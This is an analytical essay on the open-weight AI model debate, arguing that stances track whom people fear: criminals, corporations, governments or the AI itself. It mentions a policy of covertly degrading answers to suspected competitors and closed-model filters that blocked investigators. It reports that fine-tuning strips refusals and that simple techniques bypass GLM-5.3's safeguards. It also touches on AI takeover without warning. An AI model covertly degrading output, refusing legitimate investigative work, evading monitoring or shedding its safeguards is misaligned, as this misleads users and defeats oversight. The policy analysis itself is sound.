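# Assumptions about the dangerous actor in the debate over open AI models

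## What is being argued about, and who is feared

The developer of an AI model can keep it on its own servers and sell access, or publish it for anyone to download. Whether developers should publish the most capable models is one of the main disputes in AI policy. People can agree about what a model can do and still disagree about releasing it because they fear different actors. For example, two people might accept the same test results for a new model and both think it would be of real help to someone planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon. One wants it released anyway because she fears the company that owns it, which can decide who uses the model and on what terms as long as it stays on the company's servers. The other wants it withheld because he fears a terrorist who would download it, remove its refusals and run it where nobody could watch.

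The pair is invented, but some published positions are close to theirs. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that more capable systems could enable cyberattacks and the development of biological weapons, but objects to a handful of private companies deciding who may work at the frontier. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, has argued that for some highly capable models the risks of release may be extreme enough to outweigh the benefits, in a passage quoted by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Konwinski differs somewhat from the woman in the example because he rejects "openness at all costs" and asks for a well-funded research commons instead.

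### Weights, and what changes when a developer releases them

A model turns an input, such as a question, into an output. A very long list of numbers, called the model's *weights*, determines that output. Developers produce the weights by training the model on enormous quantities of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of this training at hundreds of millions of dollars for leading models. The finished weights are a file that can be copied for almost nothing.

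Outsiders can use a *closed model*, such as ChatGPT or Claude, only through its developer's website, app or programming interface (which lets other software send it requests). A model has *open weights* if its developer publishes the trained numbers, so that anyone can download, run and modify it, as with Meta's Llama 4 and R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. *Open source AI* is a fuller release, which also lets others study and rebuild the model. In *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source software, asks for the weights, the training code, and either the training data or a detailed account of how the developer built that dataset. Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2, meets that standard. Researchers used its training data and intermediate versions to add new information during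 training and watch the model memorise or forget it, which they could not have done with the final weights alone.

Many people say "open source" when they mean open weights. The difference matters here because how much openness is relevant depends on who is feared. A terrorist needs only the weights. Someone who distrusts the company may also want to know what went into the model, which the weights do little to show. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), computer scientist James Landay calls an open-weight release "open distribution" and denies that it makes the model open.

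Release changes five things.

The first is recall. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copies, which stops many casual users but does not remove copies that people have already saved or passed on.

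A developer that releases a model's weights also can't see who is using downloaded copies or for what. The developer of a closed model can see both, as terrorism researchers point out in CTC at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test*, and can cut a user off.

Users can also remove an open model's safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs, and anyone running their own copy can leave them off. Others are refusals that the developer trained into the weights, which users can undo by fine-tuning, a short round of further training on new examples. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They think that enough fine-tuning will defeat any safeguard, and that the practical goal is therefore to make removal laborious. Closed models have a weaker version of this problem,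 since users find prompts ("jailbreaks") that get around refusals.

The fourth change is private local use. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone, and a criminal gets the same privacy. Size limits this more than people tend to assume. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters by Stanford HAI's account. Even at four bits each, the weights would fill about 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory, so most people who want to run a model that large will have to rent machines. The *Background* chapter of the 2024 report on open weights from the NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, notes that a model's size also affects how well legal tools such as takedown requests work, because the largest models tend to run in commercial data centres.

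Last, anyone may modify the model. The NTIA notes that customising a trained model takes far less knowledge, money and computing power than training a new one. This lets a small team adapt a model to a language its developer ignored, but it also lets someone adapt it to do harm.

None of this is much in dispute. CSET traces both the core benefits and the core risks of open models to the same fact, that anyone can access, inspect and alter the weights. The dispute is over what follows from it, and it has been running for about a decade:

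- **December 2015:** OpenAI's founders promise to share its research with the public.
- **February to July 2024:** The US government consults on open weights. The notice appears on 26 February, according to the reply from SIIA (2024), a software industry association, and the NTIA (2024) publishes its conclusions on 30 July.
- **January 2025:** DeepSeek releases R1.
- **July 2026:** Companies and officials argue over Kimi K3, whose weights came out on 27 July, as reported by Chang (2026), in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*.

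### The four feared actors

A *private misuser* is a criminal, terrorist or lone amateur who does harm with a model and has no state or large company behind them. People who fear private misusers worry about access, because each additional person who can run the model unsupervised is another possible attacker.

People who fear *corporations* usually worry about *concentration of power*, meaning control of AI by so few companies or governments that others cannot check them. Howard (2023) argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that people inside the companies that hold a full model would have an enormous advantage over everyone who can only use it through a restricted service, and that groups with this advantage could become more powerful than any state.

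People who fear *governments* may fear a rival government or their own, and these fears often lead to opposite views on open models. CSET notes that adversaries of the United States can use weights published by American companies and skip the expensive training, which may weaken American controls on AI chip exports. This gives people who fear a rival government a reason to keep weights locked up. In 2026 a Commerce Department order forced Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to take two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline. Landay treats the episode as a preview of how access to closed models could become a bargaining chip in a trade dispute. People who fear their own government therefore have a reason to want copies that no official can switch off. A stated fear of governments is hard to interpret without knowing which government the person means and where they live.

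The fourth actor is *the AI itself*. The worry is *loss of control*, in which an AI system acts against human interests in ways people cannot correct. This could happen without anyone intending harm, and its connection to openness is the least obvious of the four, because a system that nobody can control may be dangerous even on its developer's own servers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes models that might enable acute misuse if their weights were open from models that might pose major risks however their developers deploy them.

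These four fears do not sort people into four camps. Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (2026), describe the debate as a clash between people who fear bad actors and people who fear the leading AI companies, but even in this deliberately simplified account, the first camp often fears authoritarian governments too. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, in *Views on AI aren't binary* (2024), object to this kind of sorting more generally. They discuss the quarrel between researchers concerned with AI's present social harms and those concerned with uncontrollable future systems, which they consider a false binary. They name many groups that fit neither stereotype, including security professionals, the open source community, libertarians, regulators and venture capitalists, and they know of no attempt to map the full range of views. They also list questions that divide people,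 including whether concentrated power in AI companies is antidemocratic and whether open models will pose a significant risk. Answers to these two questions may correlate, but many people hold combinations of views that neither stereotype predicts.

### The claim to be tested

This report distinguishes actor assumptions, technical beliefs and stances. An *actor assumption* is a person's view, often unstated, of who is most likely to do serious harm with AI. Howard's is that the danger comes from those who hold full models while everyone else has only a restricted service. A *technical belief* is a view about how models and attacks work that someone could in principle check, such as the view that fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. A *stance* is what a person or organisation wants done about open weights: promote them, leave them alone, test models before release, restrict them or ban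 them. In July 2024, the NTIA's stance was that the government should monitor open models but not yet restrict them. A stance needs a date or a level of capability attached because, as CSET observes, some people who favour opening today's models may oppose opening more dangerous ones later.

The claim is that someone's stance on open models is easier to guess from whom they fear than from their technical beliefs. No known study tests this directly, so the evidence has to come from policy submissions, public statements and surveys produced for other purposes.

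Two sources give some reason to expect it to hold. CSET argues that many effects of open models are ambiguous or hard to measure, and that people respond to this uncertainty by relying on the benefits or risks they already prioritise. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a study of research papers, finds something similar in the academic literature. AI safety researchers tend to approach openness in terms of misuse, and AI ethics researchers in terms of power and access, while technical answers to the question of how much central control is justified are still missing. However, neither source measures individuals' fears against their stances, and prioritising a risk is less specific than blaming a particular actor for it.

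Bristow and colleagues also give a reason to doubt this. They suggest that a root difference between the two groups they study is how likely each thinks AI is to escape human control, which is at least partly a technical belief. If they are right, then for the fourth actor the fear may be little more than that technical belief, and asking which of the two predicts better would make no sense.

People who share technical beliefs but fear different actors, and who take the stances their fears suggest, would support the claim, as the two at the start do. It would be weakened if people who fear the same actor took opposite stances. CSET describes a possible case among people who put safety first. Some oppose open models because attackers can strip their safeguards, while others favour them because more people can find and fix the flaws. If a technical belief, such as whether defenders gain more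 than attackers, cleanly divided such people, that would count further against the claim. One pair of either kind is weak evidence, because the claim is about which guess is right more often.

It is hard to separate the effect of people's fears from that of their technical beliefs, because the two tend to occur together. In the debate that Asawa and Gonzalez describe, the people who fear the AI companies also tend to dismiss warnings about misuse as "fearmongering". Their support for open weights could come from the fear, from the low estimate of the danger, or from both. Howard is a more useful case because he supposes that AI does become powerful enough to be a catastrophic threat, and still concludes that restricting access would make matters worse. But he also believes that restriction would fail, because thieves would copy the weights and volunteers could pool their gaming hardware to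 train models. Someone who shared his fear of corporations but thought that controls would work might well reach a different conclusion.

When someone has more than one fear about AI, inferring the main one from their stance on open models risks circular reasoning, because fears inferred from stances will always seem to predict them. The researcher David Evan Harris, whom CSET quotes among the opponents of open models, says it is important that no single entity acts as gatekeeper to the technology, and also that "unsecured AI" poses an enormous risk. He evidently has both worries, and his opposition to release is not independent evidence of which matters more to him. Identifying the main fear requires separate evidence, such as a survey answer or the threats a person dwells on when openness is not the topic.

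Even then, someone may name an actor in public as rhetoric while having a different reason for their stance. Bristow and colleagues point out that talk of existential risk benefits AI companies by making their products sound powerful and by encouraging rules that burden smaller competitors. Asawa and Gonzalez make a similar point about the leading AI companies' safety arguments, without accusing them of bad faith. When Anthropic did not sign an industry letter in defence of open weights in July 2026, the venture capitalist Bill Gurley attributed this to its business strategy, in a post reported by The Next Web. Any company that warns of monopoly and would profit from cheap open models can face the same suspicion. Rhetoric of this sort would make the claim look stronger than it is, because a person who picks a fear to suit a stance they already hold will show a perfect match between the two,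 even though the fear did not produce the stance.

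## The fear of criminals, terrorists and lone amateurs

Almost everyone who downloads an AI model means no harm by it. People who fear private misusers can grant this, because their argument is about a very small minority:

1. Some people want to do mass harm.
2. Most of them fail, or never try, because they lack the skill.
3. A capable enough model supplies the skill.
4. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot make the model refuse, watch what people do with it or take it back.
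5. For the worst harms, one success may be enough.

The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo illustrates the first two premises. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax bacteria over part of Tokyo and killed nobody, partly because it used a harmless vaccine strain. The fear is that an open model could give a similar group competent advice.

The general argument is older than the dispute over open models. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been good or mixed. None has been a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines a world in which anyone could build a nuclear bomb from common materials. He thinks civilisation as we know it would not survive, because police can't reliably prevent acts that nearly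 everyone condemns, and among billions of people a few would use the bomb even if they suffered greatly for it.

The chance of an attempted attack depends heavily on how many people have access. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would attempt an attack in a given year if they had the means. The chance that at least one person tries that year is about 1 percent among ten thousand users and about 63 percent among a million.

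Bostrom's possible remedies include much stronger global governance and preventive policing, perhaps with surveillance of everyone. Withholding a model's weights is milder, but it also gives some institution more control so that dangerous individuals have less power. Someone who fears governments or companies more than terrorists could accept Bostrom's whole argument and still reject such remedies.

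*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), the Centre for the Governance of AI paper that CSET quotes, made the corresponding case about AI in detail. Its main concerns were biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It estimated that Meta had spent $1.7 million to $3.4 million on computing to train the largest Llama 2 model, and that anyone could rent the hardware to run it for about $4 an hour. An attacker might not need to run it for long, since finding one serious flaw in an important system could be enough. The paper also warned that publishing one model can weaken the safeguards of others. Researchers had used open models to generate text strings that made closed models, including GPT-4 and Claude, comply with harmful requests.

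Seger and colleagues did not think that the models of 2023 posed the most extreme risks. They were concerned with models "likely to emerge in the near future", and proposed that developers should not open some of these, "at least initially". Developers would first assess what a model could do, including after hostile fine-tuning, and could then release it in stages or give researchers and auditors special access. Where the stakes were high enough, governments would enforce this through liability law, licensing or fines. The paper quotes an estimate from Anthropic that AI could give serious help to people misusing biology within two to three years, a period that has now passed.

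### What open models can now do for an attacker

Most of the recent public testing of open models concerns hacking, and much of it concerns one developer, Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu. In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights because of the cyber risk. It gave access only to selected security partners at first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai compared the model with Mythos 5, the version of Anthropic's Fable 5 without cybersecurity safeguards, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported the results:

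| Z.ai's test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding and confirming security flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| Turning flaws into working attacks (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 was about as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws, which defenders need to do as well, and clearly worse at exploiting them.

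GLM-5.3 had been released by late September. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, a report from Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the model's safeguards. In simulated attacks, simple techniques bypassed them 64 to 100 percent of the time, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards switched on. The report concludes that GLM-5.3 significantly increases the hacking capabilities available to malicious actors, and that defenders can benefit too.

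Anthropic competes with Z.ai and designed these tests itself. The tests also measure how easily the safeguards fail, not how much damage an attacker could then do. Other testers' findings are broadly compatible. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that the safeguards on the previous model, GLM-5.2, allowed it to help develop exploits. The security firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multistage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The low success rate offers little reassurance, because someone running their own copy can try again as often as they can afford, with nobody watching.

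Open models remain behind the best closed ones. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the open model GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The gap looks larger on some tests. Kimi K3, another open model, achieved the most severe outcome on none of 41 exploit tasks, while closed models did so on an average of 20, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

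These comparisons probably overstate what an attacker gives up by choosing an open model. In its preliminary evaluation of Kimi K3, CAISI disabled the closed American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full capabilities. The public versions have those safeguards on, so a criminal with an ordinary account has to choose between a stronger closed model that often refuses and a weaker open one that he can make comply.

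Attackers also have to consider whether defenders can observe their use of a model. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that attackers who used the best closed models risked exposing their techniques, goals and targets to defenders. He thinks this risk helped to hold back attackers' use of AI agents until GLM-5.2 offered similar abilities without the exposure. Saxe is inferring the motives of people who don't publish their reasons, but the inference is plausible. If he is right, even an open model well behind the best closed ones would be attractive to attackers.

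All of this is about hacking, which usually causes financial losses rather than deaths. The fifth premise, that one success may be enough, fits biological weapons much better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make such weapons. That is far from showing that the models do provide such help. The same report says that open weights benefit research and people with fewer resources, despite the problems with recalling models, maintaining safeguards and monitoring use.

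### Criminal use so far

The public record contains little evidence of open models being used for the crimes people fear most, and the strongest evidence of criminal use concerns images. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse imagery from the internet, reported that offenders were making such imagery with image models they had downloaded and could run offline. Seger and colleagues noted in the same year that users could remove the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, a popular open image model, by deleting a single line of code. This is strong evidence that criminals take advantage of the lack of refusals and monitoring, but it does not show whether open models would help with mass-casualty attacks, where the supposed obstacle is rare expertise and a single success could kill thousands.

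The most relevant published case for cyberattacks is ambiguous. In August 2026, researchers at Dream, a security company, found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. An agent is software that lets a model carry out a series of actions. Open-source agents can run on closed models, so the attack may not have involved an open model. Another government may also have carried it out, in which case it is not an example of private misuse.

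Misuse of closed models is easier to document than misuse of open models. Anthropic (2026) published case studies of people abusing Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, and tried to estimate how much AI had added to each attacker's speed, scale and depth. It could do this because the attackers were using its service. Z.ai could not write the same report about people running GLM-5.3 on their own machines, so the shortage of documented cases involving open models is weak evidence that such cases are rare.

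The Claude cases also count somewhat against restricting open models, because they show that malicious users get help from closed models too. The marginal risk of an open model, meaning how much it adds to the help these users can already get, depends on how often closed models refuse and how quickly their developers catch the people who get through.

### People who share the fear and reject restriction

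Some people who take private misusers seriously still want the weights published, in part because they think defenders need the same tools. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai makes this case on behalf of smaller defenders, who are unlikely to be among the vetted organisations that can use Mythos 5. A small hospital, for example, has software to protect and may have no other way to get a model this good at finding flaws in it. Critics reply that the developer's safeguards become weaker after the model is downloaded. Both claims could be true, in which case the result depends on the offence–defence balance. A defender who finds a software flaw can often fix it quickly, but nobody can patch the human immune system in the same way. A person could therefore reasonably accept the argument for hacking tools and reject it for biology.

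Another argument is that outlaws will get the models anyway. Even Seger and colleagues provide some support for this. Meta initially gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and they leaked within about a week. A restriction in one country also doesn't bind developers elsewhere, and the most capable open models are now Chinese. If the weights of a model as good as GLM-5.3 are already circulating, keeping an equally capable American model closed protects hardly anyone.

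The argument that criminals would evade a restriction on open models is stronger for some actors than for others. A well-organised criminal group may be able to find leaked weights, rent hardware in someone else's name and build the software needed to run the model. Someone with little skill who acts alone is more likely to give up if the model isn't on a popular website. The argument for restriction is mostly about that person, because they lack expertise. So a restriction can still be useful even if determined criminals would evade it.

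Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter *Interconnects*, uses the lack of skill as an argument for openness. According to a summary by 4o4-ai, he thinks critics wrongly assume that downloading the weights is enough to reproduce what a model can do, when it also takes computing power and tools. The argument is more convincing for a model the size of Kimi K3 than for the Llama 2 model that cost $4 an hour to run. It is also more convincing for long, complicated attacks than for advice that someone could get from a few questions. It is less reassuring about the future, because tools spread too, and a model that is good at programming can help build them.

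Others would allow release after a delay. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that open models would ideally stay a year or two behind the frontier so that the world could prepare for big risks. If they seemed likely to catch up, its author would favour a compulsory period in which defenders could use a model before its weights were released. Anthropic has already done something similar voluntarily. Fasano and colleagues write that it limited the release of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, and that models with similar abilities had arrived within five months. That head start is useful, but much shorter than the post's ideal of a year or two.

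### Waiting for a small disaster

The blogger Scott Alexander makes a different case for leaving open models alone in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten in August 2026. He expects misuse, and thinks open weights probably won't be sustainable in the long run and that a ban will follow once criminals have done enough damage. But he doesn't think people worried about AI should campaign for a ban now.

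He argues that societies resist making sacrifices to prevent a disaster that hasn't happened, then react strongly, perhaps too strongly, once one has, as they did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Campaigning for early action therefore takes a lot of effort and is likely to fail. He would reserve it for threats where waiting for the first small disaster would be too late. He includes AI takeover, because a hostile AI would try to give no warning, but not misuse.

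He predicts that hacking will cause billions of dollars in damage, lawsuits and then a panic in which governments ban open-weight AI. He allows that defenders with AI might prevent even this. He finds it implausible that hackers would bring down the whole internet while governments did nothing.

Alexander finds bioterrorism scarier, but thinks most bioterrorists are very bad at it. The median number of deaths in the non-state incidents on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist attacks is zero, and the list omits people the police caught before they released anything. He also says that most of the classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, don't scale. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. An anthrax mailing might then kill two people rather than one, and he expects governments to panic at that point and ban everything.

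The median is weaker evidence than it looks. People fear the rare attack that kills thousands, and the median would still be zero if most attacks killed nobody and one killed a million. A median of zero also fits the other side's argument, because if bioterrorists usually fail through incompetence, a capable model might supply the competence they lack. Alexander's case therefore depends less on the death tolls than on his expectation that the danger will grow gradually enough for people to notice.

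Alexander himself acknowledges the main problem. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody might attempt an attack in the interval between AI doubling the effectiveness of bioterrorism and multiplying it by a thousand. In a simple model where attempts occur at random, at an average rate of *r* per year, and the interval lasts *t* years, the chance of no attempt, and so no warning, is *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>. For an interval of one year, that chance is 61 percent if attempts average one every two years, and about 2 percent if they average four a year. Alexander answers that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, which would raise *r*. Even if attacks don't become more frequent, he thinks the hacking alone will get people's attention.

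That may be right about attention, but officials also have to learn that an open model was involved, which is harder when it ran on the attacker's own computer and no company has a record. The ban also has to help. It would stop new releases, but people would keep the copies they already had, including copies of whatever model had caused the first disaster. If that model only doubled the danger, this might be tolerable. Alexander takes some comfort from the idea that people who hold open weights can use a model but not improve on it. Yet Z.ai made GLM-5.3 better at programming and at working as an agent solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A lone amateur could hardly do the same as a large developer like Z.ai, but a model that is already public can evidently become considerably more capable.

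His stance also depends on considerations largely unrelated to who is dangerous. He believes the supporters of open weights are strong and that fighting them would use up political influence needed elsewhere. He also thinks they have a point about users becoming dependent on a few companies. Someone who shared his view of criminals and terrorists but had more faith in early regulation could favour restricting the next model.

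### How far the fear leads

Anyone who fears private misusers must accept that publishing a dangerous model's weights creates a risk that access through a monitored service mostly avoids, and so must care what a model can do before its developer releases it. This fear alone doesn't commit them to restriction. To conclude that the developer should withhold a particular model, they must also believe that it would give attackers much more than they already have, and that this advantage would outweigh the help to defenders and other benefits. They must also think that withholding the model would keep it from enough of the people they fear, and that waiting for a warning would be too risky.

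Even someone who believes all of this has a reason to hold back only certain models, and perhaps only until defences improve. These beliefs give them no reason to object to a small open model that translates documents or summarises patient records. Knowing that someone fears terrorists is therefore a poor guide to their views on open weights in general, though it should be a better guide to their views on a model that has just done well on a test of helping novices with biological weapons.

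## The fear of corporations

The company that owns a closed model can refuse a terrorist's request, search for similar requests and close his account. It can do the same to any other customer. People who fear corporations worry about the same controls that reassure people who fear private misusers, because a few companies decide how to use them and on whom.

Konwinski gives the example of a policy Anthropic adopted in 2026, which could make some answers worse, without telling the user, when the user appeared to be training a competing AI system. Researchers criticised the secrecy, and Anthropic reversed course. Konwinski objects less to the policy than to the company's assumption that it had the right to make that decision.

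A company's refusals can also obstruct defenders. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Hugging Face tried to use closed models to analyse a hack that OpenAI agents had carried out in July 2026, but its questions set off the models' security filters, so it used an open model instead. The filters may have worked as intended, but the people investigating OpenAI's agents still needed a model that no closed-model developer could switch off.

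A more ordinary fear is that corporations will charge too much. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, says he would pay ten times what AI costs him today, and fears that a handful of companies without open competitors could charge him that much. Open weights limit prices because anyone with the hardware can offer the same model. Suppose a customer values having a contract checked at $10 if a closed model does it and $9 if a slightly worse open model does, and several hosts offer the open model for $0.50. The customer comes out $8.50 ahead with the open model, so the closed model's owner can charge at most $1.50 without losing the customer. Without any competitors, the owner could charge almost $10.

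Howard describes a loop at Google in which people's use of its AI services produces data, the data improves the services, and better services attract more use. He also thinks that if people got and produced most of their information through a secret model, its owner could shape what they believe and censor whatever it liked.

### Two texts from 2023

Howard published his essay in July 2023 as a reply to a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and possibly licences to develop them. He notes that many of its authors had connections to OpenAI or Google. He argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, any more than they could guarantee it of a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on safety must therefore keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a restricted service. People inside the company can still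 fine-tune the full model, study its internals and use it to build the next one, so their lead grows. Licensing, he adds, makes it harder for anyone new to catch up and gives the licensing board the final say over who may build the technology.

He would regulate uses instead. Someone who did harm with a model would be liable for it, high-risk applications would have their own rules, and anyone connecting an AI system to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it.

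If AI stops improving, Howard thinks licensing would at worst hand some companies a fairly valuable market, which society could live with. He worries mainly about a future in which AI becomes the most powerful technology in history. This makes his disagreement with people who fear terrorists hard to settle by testing models, because a more dangerous model would strengthen both arguments by being more useful to an attacker and to whoever had exclusive control of it.

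So far, open models are not far behind closed ones. When Howard wrote, the best open models roughly matched the cheaper, second-tier commercial ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts their lag behind the best closed models at about four months. But that figure covers only models that companies have released, and Howard's fear is about what insiders have that the public doesn't.

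A company would also have to get past its own government. Mainly for this reason, *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) gives a probability of only about 8 percent to routes led by the head of an AI company, out of about 23 percent for all the routes by which fewer than 25 people could end up controlling the future. Most of the remainder involves heads of government. These are largely gut estimates, and they assume that superintelligent AI arrives this century and reliably obeys whoever controls it. They are also of little use for judging the risk of high prices or arbitrary refusals, which a company can impose without taking over anything.

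The other founding text, Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* from October 2023, is broader and milder, and has more than 1,800 signatures. The signatories concede that malicious people can abuse open models, but say the same of proprietary ones and argue that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They reject the idea that tight proprietary control is the only protection against society-wide harm, and warn that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation can concentrate power. They want independent research, public scrutiny and lower barriers for new developers.

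The statement's signatories don't ask companies to publish every model, and they say that they disagree about how developers should manage and release open source AI. Their reasons for signing probably differed too. They include Yann LeCun of Meta and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that criticises the power of large technology companies. Signing the statement is therefore poor evidence of which corporation, if any, a signatory fears.

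### The case in 2026, and what changed for Seger

Krikorian (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, made the newer version of the argument in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, a week after Mozilla signed the industry's July 2026 letter defending open weights. He points out that a closed developer's power to revoke access is a term in a contract, so it works only against the developer's own customers. He says the people Anthropic's chief executive warns about were never customers.

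The last part is too strong, because Anthropic's case studies describe people who abused Claude through its service, where the company could cut them off. But Krikorian's point about contracts also explains why someone might fear the company. A hospital that pays for a closed model can lose access to it overnight, a risk that a criminal running downloaded weights doesn't face.

Elizabeth Seger was the first author of the 2023 paper that argued against opening some highly capable models, at least initially. Yet in October 2026, according to *Media Monitor*, MIT Technology Review cited her view that the clearest argument for openness is that it makes AI a public good and keeps a few from gaining most of the power.

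She may have changed her mind less than this suggests. The 2023 paper already listed decentralised control as an advantage of openness, and it proposed withholding the weights of only some future models. She could also name the clearest argument for openness without believing that it outweighs the arguments against. Her remark doesn't imply that she now thinks terrorists are less dangerous.

The setting has clearly changed. Seger now works at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, which advises governments. In February 2026 the institute urged European countries, Britain and Japan to make open-source AI a national priority, arguing that the United States and China would probably keep dominating frontier model development. For countries in that position, the practical question is how to avoid depending on a foreign company. The 2023 paper was about when a developer should withhold a dangerous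 model. Someone could emphasize different things in answering these two questions without changing their mind about who is dangerous.

In its foreword to the Tony Blair Institute report, Ukraine says it chose Gemma, an open-weight model, as the basis for its national language model because sovereignty means owning the layer that adapts a model rather than paying for a black box. Ukraine can now modify its copy without permission. But Gemma comes from Google, and people who fear corporations disagree about whether a country escapes a company's power by building on that company's model.

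### Why openness might leave the companies in place

In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) share the fear of corporate power but doubt that openness is the remedy. They criticise vague claims about openness for diverting attention from how few companies dominate large-scale AI. They write that powerful actors use such claims to shape policy, whether by promising that openness will bring innovation and democracy or by warning that it threatens safety.

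Meredith Whittaker, who is president of the messaging service Signal, restated the case in an interview, Whittaker (2026), in *Open Source*. The mechanism has several steps:

1. Training a leading model takes huge amounts of data, labour and computing power. An earlier version of the three authors' paper, which Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes, describes the costly resources as "pooled in the hands of a few large tech companies".
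2. When one of these companies publishes a model's weights, outsiders get the finished model but not the means to make the next one.
3. Outsiders also need computing power to run the model. For a large model, most will have to rent it, and some of the biggest landlords are the same companies.
4. Anyone who builds a product on the model then has to reach customers, in competition with companies that already have billions of users and can spread their costs across them.
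5. The large companies also define the tools and standards that everyone else builds with, so outsiders' work tends to fit in with theirs.
6. The companies therefore keep what made them powerful, while the word "open" reassures people that someone has dealt with the problem.

Companies' behaviour gives the second step good support. The research firm RedMonk (2026) tracks 96 models, 51 percent of them open in some way, and finds that developers change how open their models are from one version to the next. OpenAI opened GPT-2, closed GPT-3 and opened gpt-oss. Moonshot put a more restrictive licence on Kimi K3 than on its predecessor K2, while Alibaba moved the other way. Nobody can take back published weights, but people who rely on open models depend on a few developers continuing to publish new ones.

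There is also evidence to support the fear of corporations. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) reports that about 200 models, or 0.01 percent of those on Hugging Face, account for nearly half of all downloads. When a developer withholds its data and code, everyone else inherits its design decisions by default. Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the description of training data that the usual definition of open source AI requires.

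Some writers go further and see little difference between the industry's factions, because they think a company can gain from either side's policy. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, argues that advocates of open weights would embed AI more deeply throughout the economy, while proposals for government-backed management of the most advanced models could make the companies that build them essential to writing the rules.

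Whittaker doesn't oppose open models. She says it is useful to be able to reuse or adapt a model, inspect its training data, or run it on one's own premises when confidentiality requires it. Signal uses a small open model, running entirely on the user's phone, to find faces in photographs so that people can blur them. But she objects to the larger claim that such uses reduce the concentration of power.

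### What the replies establish

A company loses some of its power if its customers can leave, even if it keeps its data centres. This is the best reply to Widder, Whittaker and West. Concentrated computing power weakens the check that open weights provide, but does not remove it. In the contract example, if the owners of the data centres raised the price of hosting the open model from $0.50 to $3, the closed model's owner could charge up to $4 instead of $1.50. That is worse for the customer, but still much better than $10.

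Prices suggest that the check is real, though the figures are rough. Krikorian says that open models do about a third of the world's AI work and collect about 4 percent of the money. The Open Source Initiative also draws on Mozilla's data but puts open models' share of use at 20 percent, measured by the volume of text processed. On these figures, closed models earn between six and twelve times as much per unit of use as open ones. Some of that difference must reflect harder tasks or better service. An advocate of openness can read the numbers as savings for users, and Whittaker could reply that companies selling closed models still collect 96 percent of the revenue.

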